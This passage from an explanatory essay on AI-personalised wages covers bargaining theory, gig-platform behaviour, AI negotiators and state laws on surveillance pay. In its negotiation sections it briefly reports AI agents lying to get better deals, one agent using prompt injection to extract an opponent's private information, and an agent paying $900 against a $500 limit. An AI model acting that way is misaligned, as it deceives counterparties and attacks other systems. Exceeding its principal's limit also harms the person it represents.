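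Applied to wages, this result means that a platform that didn't know whether it faced A or D would pay $18 until shortly before the relationship ended. A would keep a surplus of $6 an hour for most of that time, and the platform would lose money by being able to adjust A's pay. Liang's lecture notes, *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, trace this kind of loss to a seller's ability to recognise returning buyers, who then have a reason to hide how much they value the service. If buyers are anonymous, the seller makes as much without a binding promise as with one.

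*Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) similarly finds that a seller offering several goods over time does best by posting all its prices in advance. Exceptions include cases where people who value one good highly tend to value the next one less. If bird lovers usually disliked traffic recordings, A could accept low pay for bird work without suggesting that A would also accept low pay for traffic work, so A would have less reason to hide enjoying the bird work.

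All these results assume that workers plan ahead, but many don't. *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) models a mix of sophisticated buyers, who think about future prices, and naive buyers, who accept any price below their value. In a two-round example, the seller targets the naive buyers until about 63% of buyers are sophisticated, starting with a high price and then lowering it. For a platform, this would mean starting with a low wage and then raising it. Above 63%, the seller starts with a low price and earns less.

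When almost all buyers are sophisticated, however, adding a few naive ones can reduce the seller's revenue further. A refusal might then come from a naive buyer who really places a low value on the product, so a sophisticated buyer can bluff more convincingly by refusing.

When the number of rounds is unlimited, Patel and colleagues find plausible outcomes in which the seller learns a good deal and earns a substantial fraction of what it could with a binding promise, even if only a tiny share of buyers are naive. Gig workers may receive thousands of offers, so the prediction that A would earn $18 almost the whole time is probably too optimistic.

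A platform can do especially well if its workers decide each period whether to stay based only on their latest pay, as they do in the model from *Earning sans learning* (Freund and Hssaine, 2021). The platform could "learn, then discriminate" by working out who stays for less and paying those people less. In one example, this strategy's advantage over drawing everyone's pay from the same fixed distribution has no upper limit. These workers can't protect themselves by bluffing, because they don't think about future offers.

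An AI negotiator acting for A could do the thinking instead. It could refuse offers, vary how quickly it answered, and withhold A's remarks about birds. If such software became common, platforms would face more sophisticated workers than they do now.

### Whether people behave this way

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a laboratory test of the ratchet effect. Participants played employers and workers, and employers could use what a worker's early choices revealed to set worse terms later. When neither side had anyone else to deal with, many workers hid their ability. This behaviour almost disappeared when employers had to compete for workers, or workers for employers. The workers were hiding ability rather than enjoyment, but the incentive to hide it was the same.

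The effect of competition is a problem for the efficiency argument for personal pay. That argument is strongest where one employer has a lot of power over wages, which is also where workers have the most reason to hide their reservation wages. If several platforms compete for A, A has much less to fear from being known as a bird lover, but personal pay also has less inefficiency to correct.

Outside the laboratory, many gig workers refuse offers. *Sequential Offering in On-Demand Platforms* mentions widespread reports of workers who accept fewer than one offer in ten, now that the large platforms show the pay and job details before workers decide. Platforms often raise the wage after a refusal, but the higher offer may go to the next worker in line instead of the one who refused.

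In 2021 Bloomberg reported on DeclineNow, a group of couriers for the delivery company DoorDash who urged one another to turn down any order that paid less than $7, hoping the company's software would respond with better offers. This was strategic refusal on a large scale, but the couriers were responding to low pay in general, not to a discount for enjoying the work.

Most refusals are harder to interpret. A driver may turn down a trip to influence later offers or because the trip pays badly. Kala's data on Uber drivers don't include refused offers, so she can't measure how many drivers were bluffing. No study mentioned here has tested whether people hide their enjoyment of a task from software that sets their pay.

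### What hiding does to the match

If A hides a love of birds, the platform may send A recordings of traffic instead. This hurts A and wastes information that could have helped everyone. When places are scarce, the platform can give them to the keenest workers only if people's behaviour still shows how keen they are.

At a fixed wage of $19, A would be glad to reveal a love of birds, because it would bring more bird work at the same pay. With the discount, the same information becomes a reason to pay A less. A platform that uses the same records to match workers with jobs and to set their pay should therefore expect the records to become less reliable for both.

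A fixed wage doesn't make everyone honest either. D gains $1 an hour from bird work at $19 and might pretend to share A's enthusiasm to get one of the places. But A would no longer have a reason to hide that enthusiasm, and D would gain less by pretending than A would by being believed.

The effect on hiring depends on how long workers stay. If the platform deals with each worker only briefly and can't tell them apart, it returns to a single wage of $14, without the extra hiring that personal wages were supposed to bring. In a long relationship with workers who plan ahead, Hart and Tirole's reasoning suggests that the platform would pay everyone about $18 for most of the time. All four would then work, so hiring would be efficient. But the platform could have hired all four by posting a wage of $18, without collecting any data about what people enjoy.

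Personal discounts also give people less reason to look for work they like. The static example omits this effect because it starts after A has found the bird platform. At $19, finding the platform is worth $7 an hour to A, who might spend a few evenings applying and learning local warbler songs. If A expects the platform to discover that A would accept $12 and pay only that, A gains nothing from those evenings, because the neutral job would be just as good.

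### Effort and morale

Workers who can't hide their enjoyment, or don't think to, may still react when they discover that a colleague earns more. For *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018), Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani ran a month-long experiment with Indian manufacturing workers. They randomly assigned some production units to pay everyone the same daily wage, and others to pay more to workers who had been more productive beforehand.

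Where workers couldn't easily see how productive their colleagues were, unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how much output varies) and attendance by 18 percentage points. These workers also became worse at cooperating, even when cooperation was in their own interest. Where workers could clearly see that their better-paid colleagues produced more, unequal pay had no discernible effect.

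That last result weakens the case for a discount based on enjoyment. An employer can defend a pay gap by pointing to a colleague's higher output, but A is just as accurate as the colleague who earns $19. The comparison isn't exact, because the workers in the study shared a workplace, while people on a platform often work alone and may never learn what others earn. Secrecy may protect morale for a time, but workers do compare pay, as the two brothers who drove for Uber did.

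A pay cut can also reduce effort without any comparison between colleagues. In *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (2013), Kube, Maréchal and Puppe hired students to catalogue library books for an expected €15 an hour, then told some on arrival that the pay would be €10. Those students catalogued over 20% fewer books, while raising the pay to €20 produced no improvement. The cut was proportionally about as large as the one from $19 to $13.

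If A reacted in the same way, an hour of A's work would be worth $15.20 instead of $19. The platform might still choose to pay $13, because it would make $2.20 an hour, compared with nothing if it paid $19. But this profitable discount would be inefficient, because it would reduce the total gain from A's work from $7 to $3.20 an hour.

Other evidence suggests that workers' reactions depend on how they interpret the cut. Chen and Horton (2016), in *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks?*, found that online workers often quit when an employer proposed to pay them less for the next piece of work, but were more willing to stay if they got a reasonable explanation. Dong and colleagues found a calm response among people with an AI manager, but nobody had told those workers that they were earning less because they enjoyed the job, so a platform that cuts pay for this reason may not get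 the same response.

The discount might also affect the enjoyment itself. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) reviewed 128 experiments on how rewards affect intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. People who expected a payment or prize for doing an interesting task tended to spend less time on it later, when they were free to choose. The researchers' explanation is that people can come to feel controlled by the reward.

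Many of these experiments compared a reward with no reward. A gets paid either way, so those experiments may not support paying A less. A worker who knows that software will lower the next offer if it detects signs of pleasure could easily feel more controlled at $13 than at $19.

The closer the platform brings A's pay to A's reservation wage, the smaller the loss of enjoyment that would make A leave. At $13 an hour, A gets $21 in pay and enjoyment, compared with $20 in the neutral job, so A would leave if enjoyment fell from $8 to less than $7. At $19, A would stay unless enjoyment fell below $1.

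Testing low offers can drive people away for the same reason. In an example from Freund and Hssaine, Alice and Bob both average about $43 an hour over three weeks, and both would stay for $40. Bob earns roughly the same every week, but Alice earns $25 an hour in the first week and doesn't know that better weeks are coming, so she is more likely to quit. A platform that searches for A's limit could lose A in the same way. Workers already leave this kind of work often. Freund and Hssaine cite research that put turnover among Uber drivers as high as 68% over six months.

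### Whether low pay attracts people who care

Some economists argue that low pay can improve a workforce. Anthony Heyes made this case for nursing in *The Economics of Vocation* (2005). He argued that nurses with a vocation will accept lower pay than others because they get more from the job than money. A higher wage would attract more people without a vocation, so the average patient may get a less devoted nurse.

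The bird workers show how this could happen. At a posted wage of $19, A, B, C and D take the job, and they value their enjoyment at an average of $5 an hour. At $14, only A and B take it, and the average rises to $7. If people who enjoyed the work more also took more care over it, in ways the platform couldn't measure, the lower wage might lead to better work.

In *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation* (2007), Delfgaauw and Dur model an employer who can't observe how motivated applicants are. A lower wage makes it more likely that whoever takes the job is motivated, but also more likely that nobody takes it. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Besley and Ghatak model organisations with a mission, such as schools and charities. Staff who share the mission need weaker financial incentives to work hard, so matching people to missions makes the organisation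 more productive.

People can also accept low pay for other reasons. N would take bird work at $14 too, because N's best alternative pays $12. Skilled people often have better alternatives, so a low wage may keep them out. In *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi report on a recruitment drive for public jobs in Mexico that advertised 5,000 pesos a month in some places and 3,750 in others, chosen at random. The higher salary attracted applicants with higher IQ scores, and the researchers found no sign that it attracted people who cared less about public service.

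Even where the argument works, it applies to a posted wage, which the employer sets before it knows who will apply. A posted wage of $14 raises the workers' average enjoyment by keeping C and D out, but a full personal discount keeps neither out. The same four people work as at a posted wage of $19, so average enjoyment is the same, and the least enthusiastic of them earns the most under the discount.

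A posted wage of $14 also lets A benefit from being keen, because A keeps a surplus of $2 an hour and has no reason to pretend to be less keen. If a rival posted that wage while the first platform paid each person their reservation wage, A would move to the rival, and the first platform would lose the kind of worker that Heyes wants low pay to attract.

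## Pay rules an AI negotiator could follow

When an employer posts a fixed wage, its software has nothing to negotiate. Some companies have instead built software that bargains with each person, and how well A does depends on the rule the software follows.

### Where AI already bargains over pay

Pactum sells software that negotiates with suppliers for companies such as Walmart. It has also used a chatbot to negotiate its own employees' pay packages since 2021, according to Axios' *AI's next target*. The chatbot let people choose between several equivalent offers, covering benefits as well as salary. Pactum's chief executive, Martin Rand, said that men and women bargained equally hard with it, whereas men had tended to push harder in person. Pactum had only 80 employees, and Rand thought a salary chatbot would be difficult to run on a large scale. Choosing between equivalent offers also shows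 the company what an employee values, and the company could use that information in the next round.

In road freight, AI agents already settle rates with trucking firms. HappyRobot, which sells such agents, reports that one customer, Circle Logistics, books 18% of its freight with no human involved. The rate is close to a wage for a driver who owns a single truck, even though trucking firms aren't employees.

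HR Dive reports a survey of 2,131 American adults in which 47% said they would let AI negotiate their pay for them, and one in three had already asked AI about their pay or how to negotiate it. More than three quarters didn't know that AI can give biased salary advice. Ruth AI, which offers AI career advice, ran the survey with The Harris Poll, so it had an interest in finding demand for such tools.

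### When one side has the better model

Anthropic's office marketplace included an experiment that participants didn't know about. In two of the four runs, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. A broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

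People with the weaker agent didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, and people with the stronger agent rated theirs at 4.05. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. In a later Anthropic trial, which Colliander describes, agents swapped books on behalf of 201 employees. Telling agents to be ruthless improved results by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while using a stronger model improved them by six times as much.

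Simulated retail and supply negotiations show a similar gap. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) summarises research in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have in an even match. Sellers, the role a worker takes when bargaining over pay, lost up to 14% of their profit when they had the weaker agent.

People can do as well as AI in some negotiations. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) matched GPT-5 against students finishing a business-school course in negotiation. When they negotiated only the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60% of the gain. When they negotiated a job offer with several terms, the students took 54%, which was not significantly different from half. Unlike most job applicants, the students had just had coaching on that kind of negotiation. A gig worker who receives an hourly offer can usually negotiate only the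 rate, which is closer to the property case.

The models also lied more when they negotiated only over price. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% in negotiations with several terms and 50% when only the price was open. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share.

### When one side knows the other's limit

The platform in the bird case knows roughly what A would accept. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested how much such knowledge helps by having AI agents haggle over groceries. In some runs, only the buyer knew the seller's lowest acceptable price. The seller still got between 62% and 68% of the gain with all five off-the-shelf models, although bargaining theory predicts that a buyer with this advantage will take most of it. Agents that knew the other side's limit conceded too easily, while those that didn't opened with ambitious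 offers.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found something similar in simulated car sales with ten terms. Agents that received a ranking of the other side's priorities understood it well but didn't reliably profit from it. When only the seller had such a ranking, the buyer did better and the seller did worse.

A worker shouldn't rely on this. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to get the best deals it could as a buyer. When the model knew the seller's limit, training lowered the price by about 45% of the gain available. On the $7 that A and the platform have to divide, that would be roughly $3 an hour. The model also became less honest, although the training didn't reward lying. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), statistical agents built for bargaining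 captured more surplus than people or agents based on GPT-4o, so bargaining software may not need a language model. An employer can therefore use A's enthusiasm against A, and needs a rule to prevent this if it doesn't want it to happen.

### Three ways to set the wage

An AI negotiator that takes the whole surplus pays A $12 and D $18, which applies the full personal discount. Any wage between the least a worker will accept and the $19 the work is worth would leave both sides better off.

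Splitting the gain evenly sounds fairer. The mathematician John Nash gave the best-known argument for it in the early 1950s. He looked for a way of dividing gains that met four conditions:

- It treats the two sides alike if their positions are alike.
- It leaves no way to make one side better off without making the other worse off.
- It doesn't depend on the units in which either side measures its gains.
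- It doesn't change if options that the two sides would not have chosen disappear.

Only one solution meets all four. The two sides should choose the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. If v is the value of the work, r the reservation wage and w the wage, they maximise:

(w − r) × (v − w)

The two gains always add up to v − r, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The wage is therefore halfway between the two limits:

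w = (v + r) / 2

For A this is (19 + 12) / 2, or $15.50. For D it is (19 + 18) / 2, or $18.50. Since the reservation wage is the value of the best alternative minus the enjoyment value, the formula can also be written as:

w = (v + best alternative − enjoyment value) / 2

Each extra dollar of enjoyment lowers pay by 50 cents, and so does each dollar less that a worker could earn elsewhere. N, who doesn't enjoy the work but can earn only $12 elsewhere, therefore also gets $15.50. Giving workers a larger share of the gain reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If they got 90%, A would earn $18.30 and D $18.90, a difference of 10 cents for each dollar of enjoyment.

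The table compares these personal wages with two that ignore preferences. One is the $14 a single employer would choose if it had to pay everyone the same, and the other is a fixed rate of $18.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Workers' surplus | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer takes the whole surplus | $12 | $14 | $16 | $18 | $0 | $16 |
| Even split | $15.50 | $16.50 | $17.50 | $18.50 | $8 | $8 |
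| One wage, set by the employer | $14 | $14 | – | – | $2 | $10 |
| One wage of $18 | $18 | $18 | $18 | $18 | $12 | $4 |

An even split gives the platform and each worker equal shares of the gain, but the platform makes seven times as much profit from A as from D for the same work. A defender of the split can point out that the whole gain from hiring A comes from A's enjoyment, though the platform doesn't supply it. Without that enjoyment, A would stay in the $20 job, because no employer would pay more than $19 for the birds.

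Under both personal rules, the employer hires everyone worth hiring, which it does not do at the single $14 wage. But a single wage is much easier to audit. Anyone with the payroll can check whether people earned the same for the same task, though they would also have to check bonuses and access to good tasks. To audit an even split, they would need to know what the work was worth to the employer and the least each worker would have accepted, and both sides have reasons to misstate these figures. If A claimed to have the same minimum as D and was believed, the even split would pay A $18.50. If the employer claimed that the work was worth only $17, it would save $1 an hour on each of A, B and C, though it could no longer justify hiring D.

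### Why no rule can rely on the truth

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this problem has no complete solution. Suppose only the worker knows the reservation wage and only the employer knows what the work is worth. Each figure could lie anywhere in some range, independently of the other, and the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a deal makes sense. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem states that no bargaining rule can then have all of these properties:

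- A deal happens whenever the work is worth more than the reservation wage.
- Each side does best by reporting its own figure truthfully.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal has to put in money.

A will admit that $12 is their limit only if the rule leaves them at least as well off as claiming a higher limit would. The rule has to reward the employer for honesty in the same way. On average, the two rewards add up to more than the deals are worth, so somebody would have to make up the difference.

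A model that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson published in the same year shows what goes wrong. The employer and the worker each submit a figure. If the employer's bid is at least as high as the worker's demand, they agree on the midpoint. Suppose that the value of the work and the reservation wage are both equally likely to be anything from $12 to $20. In the model's standard solution, both sides exaggerate. An employer whose true value is $19 bids $17.33, and the workers respond as follows:

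| Worker | Would accept | Demands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12 | $14.00 | Works for $15.67 |
| B | $14 | $15.33 | Works for $16.33 |
| C | $16 | $16.67 | Works for $17.00 |
| D | $18 | $18.00 | No deal |

In this model, deals worth less than $2 an hour fail, including D's, which is worth only $1. Averaged over all possible pairs, the two sides get 84% of the gain they would get with full honesty.

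AI agents lose deals in this way too. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller, each of which knew only its own limit. The last price offered was 26, which would have given the seller a gain of 3.6 and the buyer a gain of 0.6. The seller rejected it, and the negotiation ended without a deal.

The theorem doesn't apply if both sides know of a wage that suits them. If everybody knew that bird identification was worth $19 to the platform, it could pay that to anyone who wanted the work, without asking about preferences. It would make no profit, though. But workers rarely know what their work is worth to a platform.

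An employer also can't avoid this problem for long by estimating enjoyment from behaviour instead of asking, because workers who know what the software is looking for can hide it. A posted wage avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on workers' reports. It can still miss worthwhile deals, as a wage of $17 would miss D.

### Using enjoyment to assign tasks but not to set pay

A platform could let its software use A's love of birds to decide which recordings to send A, but not how much to pay for them. A would then get work they enjoy without losing any pay for it. The platform might also gain if people worked more accurately or stayed longer.

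The best evidence for this rule comes from Yang and Nyarko (2026), *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, in which 344 participants negotiated the sale price of a web domain in pairs by text chat. In half of the experiment, a language model then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately, in confidence, and suggested a revised deal that took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time. People in this half were more satisfied with the final agreement than people in the other half, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. The revised deals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms.

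The order matters because information loses much of its bargaining value once the price is fixed. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide this at first, since the seller could hold out for more, but can admit it once the price is set. Yang and Nyarko also cite an experiment with simulated procurement auctions where suppliers knew which location the buyer preferred. Only 42% of suppliers recommended that location before the auction, when doing so could lower the price, compared with 94% of winning suppliers afterwards.

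On the bird platform, A could agree to $19 and only then tell a confidential assistant about the birds. The assistant could suggest that A swap recordings with a colleague who prefers traffic. But the participants sold a fictional domain, and only once, while A will face another offer next month. The rule protects A only if the software that makes that offer never receives what A told the assistant, and a platform that owns both systems would have a reason to connect them.

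An auditor could test whether an AI negotiator offers people less for work they enjoy by copying a worker's record, deleting every sign of enthusiasm and checking whether the offer stays the same. This test would miss a platform that created a lower-paid category called "hobby recordings" and sent enthusiastic workers there, so the auditor would also need to compare pay for similar work across categories.

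Under the rule, a single employer would go back to paying $14 and would not hire C and D, so the extra hiring that personal pay allows would be lost.

### A floor at the posted rate

Another rule would let the software pay someone more than the posted rate but never less. In the opening case, A would get $19. The platform could still offer more to someone who disliked the work or lived far away, so the rule keeps most of the flexibility that supporters of individually set pay want.

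The platform could easily get around this rule by posting a lower rate. If it advertises $12 and then "tops up" B to $14, C to $16 and D to $18, everyone earns what they would under the full personal discount, and nobody is paid below the floor.

The posted rate therefore has to be one that many people receive. Suppose the rule requires at least half of the platform's workers to be paid it. The platform can't post $12, because only A would accept that. Its most profitable choice is to post $14 for A and B and pay more only to C and D, as it would if its software couldn't tell A from B. A earns only $2 an hour more than under the full personal discount, but the rule doesn't reduce hiring.

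An auditor could check such a rule from the payroll alone, without knowing what anybody enjoys. The platform might respond by dividing the work into many job types, each with its own posted rate and few workers, so the auditor would have to decide which jobs count as the same.

### Volunteered preferences and stated reasons

The platform could promise to set pay using only the preferences that workers choose to share for that purpose. This would exclude A's remark to the chat assistant and the order in which A opened the recordings. Workers who would gain from sharing a preference could still do so, for instance by asking for shorter shifts instead of a raise.

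However, staying silent can still reveal how much someone enjoys the work. Suppose workers could prove how much their enjoyment was worth to them. D would prove that it was only $2 an hour and get $18. The platform would then conclude that anyone who stayed silent liked birds more than D did, which would give C a reason to speak, and then B. In the end only A would be silent, and the platform would know that A enjoyed the work most. If workers can't prove what they say, A can make the same claim as D. The promise is useful only if people who volunteer nothing still get the ordinary rate.

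Haggling also reveals information unintentionally. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists four sources of such leaks: how quickly an agent replies, how large its concessions are, how they change over time, and how many rounds it takes to settle. An agent that slows down as it approaches its limit reveals that limit to the other side. An agent can blur these signals by varying its behaviour at random. But an auditor would struggle to prove that an employer's software had ignored them, so a rule about what the software may pay is easier to check than one about what information it may use.

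Requiring the AI to explain its offers would at least expose bad guesses. If the platform explained a $13 offer by saying it believes the worker enjoys the work, A could object to the principle, and N could object that the belief is false. But N might then have to admit to needing the money, which would give the platform another reason to offer less.

An employer could evade the requirement by giving vague reasons such as "market conditions". A bargaining agent is also a poor choice to write the explanations. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had another model rate the honesty of agents that knew the other side's limit, on a scale from 0 to 4. The averages were between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for statements that are misleading but technically true. Explanations should come from the records of the pay calculation instead. An auditor could then remove the stated reason from the calculation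 and check whether the offer changed by the stated amount.

### An agent on the worker's side

Workers could use their own AI negotiators. An agent acting for A could turn down $13, point out that colleagues get $19, and avoid mentioning the birds. This would most help workers who dislike haggling or don't know what to ask for.

The agent has to know A's preferences to choose good work, and the employer's software may try to extract them. Colliander describes research by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who had AI agents conduct more than 180,000 negotiations, some of them over employment contracts. One agent tried to trick its opponent into revealing private information by using prompt injection, which means putting instructions for another AI system inside an ordinary message. Vaccaro also found that warm agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones, so an agent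 can be loyal to A without being hostile to the platform.

The agent might also ignore A's instructions. In one simulated purchase that Stanford HAI describes, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900. A worker's agent that made a similar mistake could accept a wage below the worker's minimum. A simple program outside the language model could prevent this by blocking any deal below that minimum.

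Bias is harder to block. Born and colleagues found that language models advised women to ask for less than men, and an agent with the same tendency would repeat it in every negotiation. If everyone relied on a few models, the same error could affect many people's pay at once.

A worker can't easily judge an agent by its results, as the Anthropic participants with the weaker model showed. An outside tester could replay the same negotiation with different models and publish the differences. Anthropic's researchers have suggested that agents may need something like brokers' licensing exams, and a test of whether the agent has understood its client. According to Colliander, the company has also considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules, much like a power of attorney.

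Even excellent agents on both sides would miss some deals, because each would hide its client's limit, as the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem predicts. The worker might also be at a disadvantage. An employer can buy a stronger model than most workers can afford, and a platform that offers its workers a free agent would be choosing the agent that negotiates against it. Vaccaro warns that bargaining power could become more unequal if the best agents go mainly to people with the most money.

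### When a worker offers to take less

All these rules assume that A wants to keep the $19. Suppose A writes to the platform, "I'd do it for $16 if you sent me nothing but birds." Nobody had to infer A's preference, and A can judge the trade better than any software. Refusing the offer could leave A with recordings of traffic, so a rule meant to protect A could make A worse off.

The difficulty arises when others can make offers too. Suppose the platform has two places for bird work and four people who want them at $19 an hour. If it draws lots, A has an even chance of a $7 surplus, worth $3.50 on average. If it instead takes the two lowest bids and pays both winners the same, the wage falls to about $16, where C drops out. A is then sure of a $4 surplus and B of a $2 surplus, so A gains 50 cents and B loses 50 cents compared with the draw. C and D lose their chance of a place, and the platform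 saves $6 an hour.

Before N joins, bidding sends the work to the people who like it most, because giving up pay is convincing evidence of enthusiasm. But the lowest bid may instead come from the person with the fewest options. N doesn't care about birds but would accept anything above $12, so N would underbid B and take the second place for about $14.

A platform can avoid this by offering everyone the same choice. Suppose its usual $19 rate is for a mixture of recordings, half birds and half traffic, and that nobody likes or dislikes traffic. It adds an option to do only birds for $17. Pay plus enjoyment would then be:

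| Worker | $19 for mixed recordings | $17 for birds only | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $23 | $25 | Birds only |
| D | $20 | $19 | Mixed |
| N | $19 | $17 | Mixed |

A gives up $2 for something worth $4. Being short of money gives N no reason to take the lower rate when the higher one is also available, so N keeps the $19. The platform doesn't need to estimate anyone's enjoyment, and A doesn't have to give up more than the listed price, however much A loves birds. The discount on the bird work is market-wide, like the lower pay of the tailors Adam Smith described.

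The choice protects people only while $19 remains a real option. As A and others like A take the bird recordings, D will get more traffic recordings and might leave for the $20 job. The platform could also let the $19 rate fall behind over the years, or give the people who choose it too few hours to live on, until $17 became the normal wage. An auditor could check how many hours the platform offers at each rate and whether people who ask for the higher rate get it. The platform should also not treat A's choice as evidence that A would accept less for other work, since otherwise A would have been safer saying nothing.

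## What the law allows

Laws about pay rarely address whether people enjoy their work, so whether a platform may cut A's pay from $19 to $13 because A likes birds depends on broader rules. Some restrict the information that software may use to set pay, and others restrict the pay itself. Others only require the employer to explain how it set the pay, so a platform could comply with them and still offer A $13.

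### Colorado's ban on pay based on surveillance

In 2026 the Colorado General Assembly passed *House Bill 26-1210*, which would probably have covered A's offer. The bill would have banned companies from setting individual wages with software that analyses "surveillance data". It defined this as data obtained through observation, inference or surveillance of a worker that relates to the worker's personal characteristics, biometrics or online behaviour. Online behaviour included the worker's habits, preferences, interests and financial circumstances, whether observed or inferred.

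Opening the bird recordings first is an observed habit of A's, and the conclusion that A enjoys them is an inferred preference. A conclusion that N is short of money would also count. The ban would have protected both A and N without anyone having to work out who enjoyed the job.

The bill covered self-employed gig workers as well as employees, but not government workers. A company couldn't have avoided it by sorting workers into pay bands by their tastes, because the ban also applied to wages for groups with shared characteristics. It also applied to how tasks were assigned, if this directly affected what people earned. If bird recordings paid $19 and traffic recordings paid $15, the platform couldn't have used A's love of birds to send A more bird recordings, even though A would have welcomed them.

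The main exception was for pay based solely on data directly related to a worker's seniority or to "the tasks the worker was hired to perform", which the company had to prove. A platform might have argued that A's enthusiasm for bird recordings is data about the task. The wording left some room for that argument, but it seems strained because the bill's examples of such data were a worker's performance and the new business they bring in. *House Floor Amendment* (2026), a narrower proposal that the Colorado House rejected in March, would have left more room, because it would have banned only surveillance data unrelated to a worker's duties, qualifications, productivity or experience.

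A company that relied on the exception also had to tell workers in plain language, before hiring them, what data its software used and how. Any company using such software had to publish procedures for checking the data, answering workers' questions about particular wages and letting them challenge errors. N could have used these procedures to dispute a record that described N as a bird lover.

### The governor's veto

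Colorado's House passed the final version of a bill to prohibit surveillance price and wage setting by 41 votes to 23, and the Senate passed it by 19 to 15, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on 2 June 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting*, 2026).

The bill covered software only if it was a "substantial factor" in a price or wage, which the bill defined as anything more than a trivial or incidental factor. KUNC's *Polis vetoes “surveillance pricing,” arbitration and plastic waste reduction bills* (2026) quotes the governor's objection that the bill was too broad because it would cover "any technology that incidentally influences a price or wage amount". Polis was wrong that it covered incidental influences, but right that the threshold was low.

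Polis also objected that the bill would punish companies for lowering someone's price as well as for raising it. For wages, the equivalent is a ban on individual raises. A platform that normally paid $14 couldn't have offered D $18 because it inferred that D was less keen on birds, so it would have lost the extra hiring that the efficiency argument relies on. Finally, Polis considered the bill redundant because he had recently signed a law that requires companies to tell people when they use AI to make consequential decisions about them. Under that law, A might learn that software had set the offer, but the offer could stay at $13.

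The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had asked for the veto in May. Writing for the Chamber, Richards (2026) argued in *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* that the bill defined surveillance data so broadly that businesses couldn't tell what was legal. The Chamber also feared that letting individuals sue would encourage abusive lawsuits, and wanted public officials to enforce any such law. And it argued that software can help the most price-sensitive customers by offering them targeted discounts.

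The argument about discounts is much weaker for wages. Someone who can't afford the full price may benefit if a seller works out how little they can pay. But personalised wages tend to work against people with little money, because an employer who works out how little they will accept can offer them less, and they can't afford to refuse the job.

Representative Javier Mabrey, a sponsor of the bill, said that people put their most intimate thoughts into their phones, and that companies use the data to decide what to pay and charge them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group that testified for the bill, rejected the governor's claim about discounts. Its *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) cited the bill's "carefully crafted exemptions". The bill listed eight exceptions for prices, including loyalty programmes and discounts for groups such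 as students, but only one comparable exception for wages. EPIC's reply therefore does less to answer the complaint that the ban on personal pay was too broad. Democrats have promised to bring back some of the vetoed proposals next year, when Colorado will have a new governor.

### A stricter bill in New York

The New York State Senate's *S. 9132* (2026), as introduced in February, would ban employers from combining a pay algorithm with personal or behavioural data. Behavioural data includes a worker's preferences, interests and "vulnerabilities", as well as anything software infers about their attitudes.

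The bill makes it harder than Colorado's does to argue that a love of birds is data about the task. It exempts only software whose inputs are limited to job requirements, job performance, qualifications, labour market conditions and the local cost of living. Enjoyment isn't on the list, and customer reviews don't count as job performance. An earlier version of Colorado's bill also allowed cost-of-living data, but legislators removed that provision from the final version (LexBlog, 2026).

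If A sued, the employer would have to show that the difference in pay "was due only to lawful factors". This would help A, who can't see how the software works. A could recover actual losses or $3,000 for each violation, whichever was larger, and a court could triple the damages for a wilful violation. If A lost $6 an hour, it would take 500 hours of work to lose $3,000. But the bill applies to employers, so a platform could argue that its workers are self-employed and so not covered.

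### Bans on inferring emotions

AB 1883 is the most relevant of several workplace AI laws that California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed in autumn 2026. It became law on 30 September. According to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), it bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or to collect neural data, which are measurements of activity in the nervous system. An employer that gave A a headset that used AI to detect pleasure from brain activity would break both rules. California laws generally take effect on the following 1 January, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

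An analysis for the California Assembly called the practices covered by an earlier version of the bill "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings* (2026) mentions nurses who said automated systems had rated their tone of voice with patients. The California Farm Bureau complained in *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) that the law would severely restrict productivity monitoring. The final text allows such monitoring if the software neither infers emotions nor collects neural data.

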